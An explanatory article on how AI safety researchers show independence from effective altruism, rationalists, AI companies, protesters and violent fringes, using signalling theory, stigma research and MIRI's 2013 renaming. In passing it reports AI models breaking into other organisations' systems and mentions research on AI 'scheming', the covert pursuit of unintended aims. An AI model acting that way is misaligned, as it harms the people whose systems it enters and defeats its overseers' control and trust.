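# How AI safety researchers show independence from hype-driven and fringe groups

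## The communities that AI safety researchers are confused with

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Its researchers share a history, a vocabulary and often funders with several communities that have worse reputations, and outsiders tend to confuse them. An official or a journalist may take the same researcher for a singularity enthusiast, an effective altruist, a publicist for an AI company or a street protester. Recently, outsiders have also begun to confuse researchers with small groups linked to violence. Many researchers try to show that they are separate from some or all of these groups. Some of the confusion is simply mistaken, but some has a basis in the field's history and funding.

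### Who does the research

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on biased algorithms and privacy. They also document that AI safety researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. This narrow usage probably hurts the field's reputation, because it ties the field to the claims that outsiders find hardest to believe. It also sets the field against AI ethics, which studies the harms that AI already causes. Some AI ethicists regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

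Much of AI safety researchers' daily work is closer to ordinary engineering than the public debate suggests. They measure what a model can do, attack it to find its weak points, trace the computations inside it, and look for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ teams for this, as do non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which specialises in testing the most advanced models. Universities do less of it, partly because they cannot afford the computing power. The US government has its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

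None of these institutions looks fully independent from outside. Company researchers may have the best access to models, but their employer reviews their papers before release. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes a large review staff whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look and seldom about whether it was right. Non-profits avoid that pressure but depend on donations. People also move between all of these institutions. Paul Christiano led alignment work (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, out of which METR grew, and became head of safety at the government's centre. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His wife advises the field's best-known funder on AI. Nothing in that career is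 improper, but an outsider could understandably see one circle of friends.

### From mailing lists to foundations

The field's oldest organisation began among transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to three of their mailing lists. The singularity is the point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. In July he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Many AI safety researchers now want to prevent or delay the kind of AI it set out to build. Over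 the next few years, Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and making it safe became the priority.

The early supporters resembled the early audience. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, and the institute held its Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. During this period Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, and the website LessWrong and the rationalist community formed around them. A few established academics brought the subject to a wider public. A 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a thought experiment about a paperclip-making AI famous, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

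Much of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and, according to Transformer, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Federal agencies showed little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors like Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which reports on the field's closed circle, discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too.

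Some critics treat the whole lineage as a single ideology, to which they give the acronym TESCREAL.

### The neighbours

Singularity enthusiasts expect self-improving machines and look forward to them. Today's effective accelerationists are similarly optimistic and want companies to develop AI as fast as they can. They oppose safety researchers on policy, but both groups expect AI to be enormously powerful soon. A computer scientist who doubts this has little reason to care that one group is hopeful and the other afraid.

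The rationalist community is harder to separate from AI safety, because many researchers post their findings on LessWrong and say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field. The site also hosts posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the community of salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and he connects these accusations to its alumni asking the public to trust them on AI. The essay is personal and hostile, so it is better evidence of the community's reputation than of how most of its members behave.

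Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s, when two financial professionals founded GiveWell to find the most effective charities and two Oxford philosophers asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to fighting poverty. The movement later took up farmed animals and global catastrophes. Its leaders object when people equate it with AI safety. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. He may well be right, but effective altruists still fund a large part of AI safety, so a researcher with no interest in the movement can still be paid with money that came from it.

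AI safety researchers can be confused with AI companies, which employ many of them and also gain from dramatic claims. Transformer describes a practice of "safety-washing", in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own firm as the responsible one that must build it first. Anthropic attracts most of this suspicion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warned investors of existential risks, and that the market valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. Nolan also found prominent safety figures who had distanced themselves from Anthropic, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told her that it was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Online influencers make the same kind of dramatic claims on a smaller scale to attract views.

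Protest groups want governments to halt or ban some kinds of AI development. PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations, while members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had been a researcher at Anthropic until September, so it is not always easy to tell researchers and protesters apart.

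The violent fringe is tiny. The Zizians, a handful of people around a blogger who writes as Ziz, came out of the Bay Area rationalist scene and turned against its institutions years before they became known. Police and prosecutors have linked members to several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. The group's quarrels were only partly about AI. The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected violence more directly to the AI debate.

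### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of FTX did more than any other event to turn effective altruism from an asset into an embarrassment. FTX was an exchange where customers bought and kept cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which used billions of dollars of the customers' deposits. In November 2022, doubts about Alameda's finances set off a rush of withdrawals that FTX could not pay, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

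Bankman-Fried had been the public face of effective altruism. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a course effective altruists had recommended to talented graduates. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that he was also an early investor in Anthropic. FTX's charitable fund had made grants for AI safety too, so people who had never met him had accepted his money or hoped to.

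The fraud also seemed to confirm an old suspicion about effective altruism. Its followers judge actions largely by their results, and *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial published in Hindustan Times, observes that such reasoning plays down duties like keeping one's promises. Stealing from customers to give to the world looks like a textbook example of the problem. But it is doubtful that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treats his candid exchange with a journalist after the collapse as an admission that the altruism was a cover for seeking wealth and power. If so, the doctrine didn't cause the fraud, but the movement's leaders still look like poor judges of character. AFP reports that effective altruism had grown steadily until 2022 and then went through several difficult years.

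### Credulous, partisan or dangerous

The bad associations are of three kinds, and a reply that works against one may be useless against another.

AI safety researchers can seem credulous, as if they believe or spread hype, meaning claims about AI's power or danger that go beyond the evidence and serve the interests of those who make them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off the field as "very fringe". One group of researchers has made a more careful criticism, comparing studies of "scheming" in AI systems (the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, which read more into the animals' behaviour than was there. The group takes the risk seriously and worries that a close-knit community that expects rogue AI will over-interpret what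 it finds. Better experiments, modest claims and review by people outside that community would answer this criticism.

Such work does little for a researcher who seems to act for a movement with a doctrine and a funder. Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* concerned the Horizon Institute, whose leaders had previously held jobs with ties to the movement. When Anthropic asked METR to investigate incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) denied that METR was independent, citing its staff's links to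 effective altruism. Transformer had already listed several similar ties, and its writer concluded that they at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The facts support that conclusion, but the Blaze's talk of "globalist" loyalties goes far beyond them. Even a flawless paper would not answer either complaint, because both are about funding and personal connections. Disclosure, other sources of money, or rules that keep a funder away from the findings might answer them.

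The remaining fear is that a researcher's ideas or friends are dangerous. Someone who believes that a company may kill everyone might conclude that violence against it is justified, and outsiders want to know what stops others who share that belief from concluding the same. Good methods and clean financial accounts don't address this fear, so researchers need to reject violence openly and act accordingly.

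Critics often use the word "cult" for all of these charges, so a researcher who wants to reply first has to work out which one is meant. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was talking about credulity when she compared academics' suspicion of the field to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Accelerationists who speak of a well-financed doomsday cult mean a lobby. An Anthropic hiring manager used the word as a joke in a text message to a job candidate. The Washington Post saw the message, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes it.

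### Whose opinion counts

Machine-learning researchers decide whether the work counts as science. Krueger has written that some claims popular on LessWrong convince established academics that its users are very confident but know little. Officials choose whether to listen to safety researchers, and in Washington in late 2026 the accusation of partisanship mattered most. A White House memo attacked EA as "globalist" and sectarian, according to an Axios report that Yáñez-Richards (2026) cites, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first thought the post was satire.

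Journalists label these communities in different ways. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for ordinary listeners, separates "safetyists", who do research and advocacy, from effective altruists, who mostly fund it. The guide places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he is the founding figure of the rationalists and has spent his career on research and advocacy. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* avoids this problem by grouping people according to whether they want to slow AI down or speed it up.

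Recruitment and funding give researchers reasons not to distance themselves from the rationalist and EA communities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and for some young people the connection to those communities is part of the appeal. Funders with roots in EA may dislike hearing a grantee disown it, so a statement that reassures a Republican official could damage a researcher's standing with the foundation that funds them.

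### When the fringe view became common

In September 2026 the fear of human extinction from AI spread beyond specialists. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios noted that many people saw this as a public-relations blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale, though Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had long given odds of 10% to 20%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, demanded restrictions at the same Washington conference.

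The public was already uneasy about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. On a stricter question, 33% of Americans still saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to a survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most academics had recently dismissed that belief.

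A researcher no longer looks eccentric just for taking extinction seriously. Great certainty, demands for an outright ban, associates and funding sources still set people apart. The subject has also become partisan. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) recounts that Trump has repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax". In addition, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans rated the risk of extinction high. Accusations of partisanship now carry more weight with policymakers, even as the public becomes less receptive to accusations of credulity.

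## When a claim of independence is believable

A researcher's denial of belonging to a discredited group is weak evidence, because members can deny it too. Officials and journalists can't observe loyalties, so they must judge by what people say and do. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly between employers and job applicants, and their models help distinguish believable claims of independence from empty ones. Sociologists and psychologists have studied questions the models leave out, such as why a connection to a discredited group harms a person's reputation and why denying it can make the harm worse.

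### The cost of faking

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. He answered that able people can do something that others would find too burdensome to copy.

In a simple version of his model, one kind of worker produces goods worth 1 to an employer and another kind produces goods worth 2. Education adds nothing to what either produces, but each unit of it costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive worker gets the education because it costs 0.75 and raises the worker's wage by 1, while the less productive worker doesn't because the same raise would cost 1.5. Employers who treat the qualification as a mark of ability turn out to be right, although Kurlat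 and Scheuer, who extend the model, describe education in it as "purely wasteful".

The same reasoning applies to organisations. Call an organisation "tied" if it is closely connected to a discredited group, and "independent" if it isn't. Let B stand for what an organisation gains when its audience believes it to be independent, such as grants or access to officials. A signal separates the two kinds when

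cost to an independent organisation < B < cost to a tied organisation.

If B is greater than both costs, both kinds send the signal and the audience learns nothing from it. If B is smaller than both, nobody sends it.

A signal of independence may stop working when the reward for being believed grows. Suppose being believed is worth $500,000 to an organisation, and an outside audit of its accounts costs $50,000 in fees and staff time. An independent organisation will accept the audit, but one with a secret patron who gives it $2 million will refuse, because it would also lose that money. If being believed were worth $3 million, the second organisation would do better to give up its patron and pass the audit.

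Trying to prove independence can make an organisation more independent, whereas in Spence's model getting a qualification doesn't make an unproductive worker productive. An organisation that gives up its patron to pass an audit has cut the financial tie the auditor was looking for, even if it did so only for its reputation. Friendships and shared beliefs may survive.

A "costly signal" of independence is one that an organisation with ties to hype-driven or fringe groups would struggle to fake, even if an independent organisation can send it easily. An organisation that has published its donors' names every year since it was founded can send a journalist the list in a minute for free. One that was hiding ties would have to invent years of records and hope that no donor, bank or tax authority held different ones. A full-page newspaper advertisement denouncing a fringe group is weaker evidence,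 despite the expense, because a group with ties and the same budget could buy the same page.

Elmore, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends hard-to-fake signals against people who dismiss them as showing off. She imagines a food company that refuses safety tests because it has nothing to prove. Its food might be safe, but customers could no longer tell. One reader warned in reply about competition between signallers, giving the example of China's Cultural Revolution, when chanting slogans was easy and the hard-to-fake signal of loyalty was attacking a "reactionary" professor with a knife. Researchers who compete to show distance from a suspect group face a much milder version of this danger, since each new denunciation has to be harsher than the last to stand out, and the harshest may be unjust to its targets.

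Spence also distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, which they can't. Many of the facts that critics hold against AI safety researchers are indices. Researchers can't change where they first published or who paid for their doctorate. They can only disclose these facts and let others weigh them alongside their later conduct.

### When talk is cheap

Saying that one has nothing to do with a group takes almost no effort. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, which *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". The last term means that the words affect people's gains or losses only through the listener's reaction.

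Cheap talk can still be informative. Two friends who are trying to meet believe each other about where they are, because neither gains by lying. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the speaker can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but that the listener does just as well to ignore the words when their interests are exactly opposed, a result economists call babbling. Claims of independence are close to babbling, because nearly every organisation would like to seem independent whether it is or not. If a particular wording made listeners more trusting, organisations with ties to hype-driven or fringe groups would use it too, and listeners would learn to ignore it.

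Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests partly differ from the listener's will reveal only a range within which the truth lies. Suppose organisations are scored from 0 (wholly tied) to 1 (wholly independent), every score is equally likely, and each organisation wants listeners to place it 0.1 above its true score. Listeners can't trust an exact figure, because every organisation would inflate it. They can trust a report of "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 0.3. They take "low" to mean 0.15, the middle of that range, and "high" to mean 0.65. An organisation whose true score is 0.3 would like to be placed at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Those below 0.3 do better with "low" and those above it with "high", so everyone reports honestly.

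In general the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, where b is the amount by which organisations want to exaggerate. When b reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and listeners learn nothing. An organisation that wants to look as independent as possible, whatever the truth, is well past that point. One that wants only a little more credit than it deserves can still give a rough but honest answer. The label "EA-adjacent" resembles such an answer, since an organisation that uses it admits a connection to effective altruism without saying how close the connection is. Aumann and Hart prove that a long conversation can sometimes achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal.

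A precise denial can be a costly signal, even though it consists only of words, because others can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. "We share none of that group's values" is very close to pure cheap talk. "We have taken no money from that foundation since 2022" is much closer to the other end, because a journalist can look for the grant. If a lie has a probability p of being exposed and exposure would cost the liar L, the expected cost of lying is p × L. With $500,000 to gain and $5 million to lose, lying stops paying once the chance of exposure is above 10%.

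Listeners can also infer more from an organisation's silence when they can check the facts. The organisation with the cleanest accounts has good reason to publish them. Listeners then think worse of those that haven't published, so the next cleanest does too, and so on. In practice this stops early, because some honest organisations can't afford an audit or have donors who want privacy.

### A worked example

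Under Bayes' rule, how much a signal should change a listener's mind depends on how often organisations with ties to hype-driven or fringe groups send it compared with independent ones. All the figures here are invented, but they illustrate how much a denial and an audit differ as signals.

Suppose that out of 100 organisations, 20 are closely tied to a discredited group and 80 are independent. With no other information, a listener should put the chance that any one of them is tied at 20%. Suppose also that 95% of the independent organisations and 90% of the tied ones deny being tied to the group, while 70% of the independent ones and 10% of the tied ones open their funding and membership to audit.

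| What the organisation does | Independent | Tied | Chance that it is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a denial | 76 | 18 | 19% |
| Issues no denial | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Opens itself to audit | 56 | 2 | 3% |
| Doesn't open itself to audit | 24 | 18 | 43% |

The denial lowers the listener's estimate only from 20% to 19%, while silence raises it to 33%. Denials have therefore become compulsory, even though the audience learns almost nothing from them. The pressure to issue a disavowal like PauseAI's of April 2026 comes largely from what people would infer from its absence. A disavowal may have other uses, such as showing a movement's own members what it won't tolerate, but those don't depend on whether outsiders believe it.

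Silence is only weak evidence of a tie while denials are unusual. Suppose 30% of independent organisations and 25% of tied ones issue them. Then 56 independent and 15 tied organisations are silent, and the chance that a silent one is tied is 21%, barely above the listener's starting estimate of 20%. Silence becomes damaging only when nearly everyone else has issued a denial. Organisations that issue denials to protect themselves therefore make it harder for others to stay silent.

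The audit does far better, cutting the figure to about 3%, but it disadvantages the 24 independent organisations that don't take part. Someone who knows only that an organisation refused will put the chance that it is tied at 43%. Some of the 24 may have good reasons for refusing, and it would help them to state those reasons and offer other evidence that outsiders can check.

The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that tied organisations rarely pass an audit. If the auditor is a friend of the organisation, or looks only at the documents it chooses to hand over, half of the tied ones might pass, and passing would then lower the figure only to 15%. An organisation that wants to prove its independence therefore needs an auditor whose own independence is believable, and one may be hard to find in a field where so many people know each other. The second assumption is the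 listener's starting point. Someone who begins at 60% will still be at 59% after a denial and at about 18% after an audit. Kurlat and Scheuer's extension of Spence's model realistically allows for listeners who start with different amounts of information. A machine-learning professor can read a safety researcher's papers, while a Senate aide may know only what a hostile article said about the researcher's funding.

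### Courtesy stigma and boundary work

Besides reasoning about what a connection implies, people also think less of others simply because of the company they keep. In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term courtesy stigma for the discredit that spreads to people connected with a stigmatised person, such as the daughter of a former convict. She has done nothing wrong, but others treat the two as alike in some respects. Goffman thought that the stigma weakened with each further step from the stigmatised person, and that it gave people a reason to avoid or end such relationships.

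Several links can separate an AI safety researcher from a discredited person. For example, a foundation may pay the researcher's salary with money from donors who support a movement whose best-known benefactor committed fraud. An audit can show that none of the researcher's money came from the fraudster, which should reassure listeners who were worried about the money. It may do little for listeners who simply find the whole group distasteful. Field studies of stigma by association are needed to find out how common such listeners are.

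Researchers can also respond by drawing a line between their own field and its neighbours, which the sociologist Gieryn (1983) called boundary work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Gieryn studied how scientists draw this line in public, whereas philosophers had long looked for the property that makes science different from everything else. He found that scientists credit science with whichever qualities best set it apart from the rival at hand.

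John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, had rivals in the Church, which had authority over education, and in practical engineers, who many Britons thought had built the railways and telegraphs without any help from scientists. He presented science as useful and grounded in observation when he argued against religion. When he argued against the engineers, he presented it as theoretical and valuable for its own sake, and asked what the practical value of Homer's *Iliad* was. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose which side to emphasize against each rival.

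Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh used boundary work to expel phrenologists, who also claimed to be scientists and believed they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Critics accused the phrenologists of having religious and political ambitions, making claims too vague to refute, and appealing to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, answered that the experts couldn't judge him fairly because most had already expressed contempt for his subject. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, which was in effect a demand for a costly signal. The university refused Combe a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenological section. Psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas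 without accepting the phrenologists as scientists.

AI safety researchers can be on either side of such a dispute. Academics have made complaints about them that resemble the anatomists', and the researchers may in turn call the rationalists or the protest groups unscientific to look more respectable. The anatomists happened to be right about skulls, but winning the argument over who counts as a scientist is not evidence of being right.

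In Gieryn's third case, the US National Academy of Sciences drew the line between science and technology in different places within one report. In 1982 it wanted to keep the government from restricting scientific communication that might help the Soviet Union. It separated basic university research from military technology when it argued against controls, but stressed how much technology depended on basic research when it hinted that the government should pay for more. A group that tests AI models might similarly stress its distance from AI companies when it talks to regulators, and its close access to those companies when it talks to donors. Both descriptions can be true, so a listener who has heard only one should ask for the other.

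In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. If he is right, no signal can prove that AI safety as a whole is legitimate science. Researchers have a better chance of proving narrower claims, such as those about who pays them and who can stop them from publishing.

### Denials that strengthen the link

Denying an accusation means repeating it, which can backfire. In *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*, Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992) gave people statements to read that appeared to come from newspapers or reference books and that affirmed or denied a claim. When readers already thought a claim was false, a denial made them believe the claim more. Denials in newspapers raised belief almost as much as affirmations did. Readers may have wondered why anyone would deny something that nobody had suggested.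 The effect vanished when the experimenters asked readers to think about what the statements implied.

The worked example can account for this result. Suppose an organisation's audience has never heard of the discredited group and puts the chance of a tie at 5%. They learn from the denial that someone has made the accusation. If that news raises their estimate to 20%, the content of the denial lowers it only to 19%, so the organisation would have done better to keep quiet.

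Memory may add to the damage. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played students a recorded description of a house that mentioned six objects as present and six as absent. Right afterwards, students wrongly remembered an average of 1.7 of the six absent objects as present, about the same as for objects the recording never mentioned. A week later, the average had risen to 3.0 for the absent objects but was still 1.8 for the unmentioned ones. The psychologists caution that the result might come from mentioning the objects at all, rather than from saying they were absent. Objects in a description of a house are also a less emotional subject than an accusation of belonging to a cult.

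Reason's *Hit or Myth* summarises an explanation of such errors by Ruth Mayo, a psychologist at the Hebrew University. In her account, people store the denied idea with a "negation tag", and many of them lose the tag over time. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) also studied why some messages are easier to negate than others. A denial is easier to remember correctly when the denied quality has a ready opposite, because people can store the opposite instead. They can remember "not guilty" as "innocent", but "not a cult" has no ready opposite, so they are left remembering "cult". A researcher would do better to say what their organisation is and who oversees it.

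Later research gives less reason for alarm. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* found little evidence that repeating a false claim in order to correct it makes people believe it more, and traced the only clear demonstration of this effect to an unpublished manuscript about a flu-vaccine leaflet. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people. Participants read invented news stories, such as one about a footballer left out of an important match. Some also read a denial from the club's chairman that a failed drug test was the reason, although they had not been told that it was. On average, the denial didn't increase suspicion, either immediately or a week later.

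The exception was a denial that readers had cause to distrust. In the third experiment, a city spokesperson denied that the cost of a sports arena had caused a budget deficit, and one participant concluded, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". The evidence is mixed, because such denials increased suspicion when people answered in their own words but not when they used rating scales. Prike and colleagues add that it may be rational to distrust a self-serving denial. An organisation under suspicion may have the same problem, since its audience already distrusts it.

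Denials may work better when they come from other people. *Negating the Effects of Fear Appeals in Election Campaigns* reports an experiment in which a candidate lost votes after a credible source called the candidate dangerous. A denial from a second credible source was an effective reply. Offering another explanation also helps. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) told people about a politician who had suddenly resigned and hinted at a link to a scandal. Evidence that the hint was false didn't undo the damage to the politician's reputation, but giving a different reason for the resignation worked significantly better. People want to know why something happened and will keep a discredited explanation if they have no other. When critics claim that a researcher warns about AI because a donor pays for warnings, the researcher should explain what did persuade them and, if possible, show that they held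 the view before they received the money.

### Four questions to ask

Anyone who wants to judge a claim of independence can ask four things about it.

- Can an outsider check it? A named donor, a dated grant or a published contract gives a journalist something to look for, but a statement of values doesn't.
- Would a tied group do the same? If it could do so easily, the signal says little, however much it cost. The answer depends on what the group would have to give up or forge.
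- Did the organisation do it before anyone demanded it? Once an accusation is public, silence becomes expensive and tied groups have more reason to go along. An audit can still be informative at that stage if it is thorough. A denial is worth least then, although that is when organisations usually issue one.
- Can the organisation withdraw it? A promise to publish an auditor's findings means less if the organisation can dismiss the auditor after a bad report. In the same way, a donor who has handed over ten years' money in advance has less power over a research group than one who decides every year whether to renew the grant.

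## The case for visible separation

Some people in AI safety believe that outsiders won't listen to researchers who seem to associate with odd or partisan groups. A professor or Senate aide may spend only a minute on an unfamiliar organisation, and will decide from its name, website and associates whether to read further. If these suggest a cult or a lobby, people won't read the research, however good it is. Most people who dismiss an organisation never tell it, so it has no chance to correct them.

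Supporters of separation can believe that some connections drive away more listeners than they attract, without thinking that the fringe groups are wrong. Losing those listeners matters a great deal if they could help prevent a catastrophe. When a connection is misleading, cutting it also corrects an error, as an astronomer does when someone calls her an astrologer.

The Singularity Institute put visible separation into practice in the winter of 2012–13, when it gave up its best-known event and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

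### A word that put people off

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had already asked LessWrong readers for a new name in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He described a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had made the word famous with a 2005 book about accelerating technological progress. The institute used it to mean self-improving AI, which could arrive even if Kurzweil was wrong about that acceleration. A friend of Muehlhauser's in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

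Several readers supported changing the institute's name. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of it. Another argued that telling such people about the different kinds of singularity would do little good, because they would hear a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves.

Other readers doubted the plan. One called it an expensive and risky move based on "mere anecdote" and proposed adding a tagline about safety to the website. Another pointed out that the old name attracted clever people comfortable with strange ideas. A third asked whether academics who got past the name would be any more impressed by the institute's arguments, many of which seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Another complaint was that two of the institute's listed advisers were trying to build the kind of general AI that it considered too dangerous to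 build without a proof of safety.

The most hostile reader argued that a new name would make a "crackpot research organization" harder to recognise. This is a reasonable point, because a name that accurately reveals an organisation's beliefs saves everyone time. But the old name had misled the AI researcher in Muehlhauser's story, who criticised a theory the institute didn't rely on.

### The sale of the Singularity Summit

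Muehlhauser expected to keep the old name for at least another year, but a sale probably brought the change forward. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the annual Singularity Summit, the institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The university, which Kurzweil had co-founded, ran courses on fast-moving technologies for entrepreneurs and executives. The institute agreed to find a new name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

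In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and would now spend much more of its money on research. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the institute's courses in clear thinking.

MIRI took its new name in January 2013. It said that in its market research, researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", by which they presumably meant committed to one view of AI's future. They also advised a general name because an organisation's activities can change, and MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as models. MIRI didn't report how many researchers it had asked or how it had chosen them, so we can't tell how common the feeling was. But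 MIRI hoped to hire these people, and losing more than a very few would have hurt it.

### What the institute gave up and what it gained

MIRI lost a valuable event when it sold the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* puts the usual attendance at over 800 and lists speakers such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Peter Norvig. A supporter's history, *The Singularity Wars*, calls the event the institute's "premier PR mechanism", because famous guests made it look serious by appearing on stage. The Summit also brought in much of the institute's revenue, according to one of Muehlhauser's readers. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, left too, partly because of the sale, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

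However, the institute was paid for what it gave up. Neither side announced the price, but most of the money went into a fund for a research team. A group of singularity enthusiasts that needed cash might have accepted the same offer, so the sale alone is weak evidence of what the institute believed. MIRI told supporters that its mission was unchanged, and it planned to help produce some later Summits. One LessWrong reader welcomed the new name but noted that the same people were still doing the same things.

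The sale does better on the other tests of a claim of independence. Anyone could check who owned the conference and the web address. No scandal had forced the institute to act, and it couldn't easily reverse the decision because another organisation now owned the name.

MIRI's promise to do more research was harder to fake than its new name, because it would eventually have to show results that mathematicians and computer scientists could judge. It had started this work in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others spent a week on one mathematical problem. They estimated that their result was worth one to three papers.

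There is some evidence that outsiders thought better of the institute after it changed its name. Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with improving its reputation among donors and its relations with AI researchers and effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder, describes MIRI as having moved from publicising AI safety to technical research in 2013. But the new name doesn't explain all of the improvement, because interest in AI risk grew rapidly in 2014 and 2015 and brought money to similar organisations that had not changed their names. Without a survey of AI researchers before and after the change, nobody can separate the two effects. The most likely benefit is a modest one, that fewer people took the institute for a branch of Kurzweil's movement.

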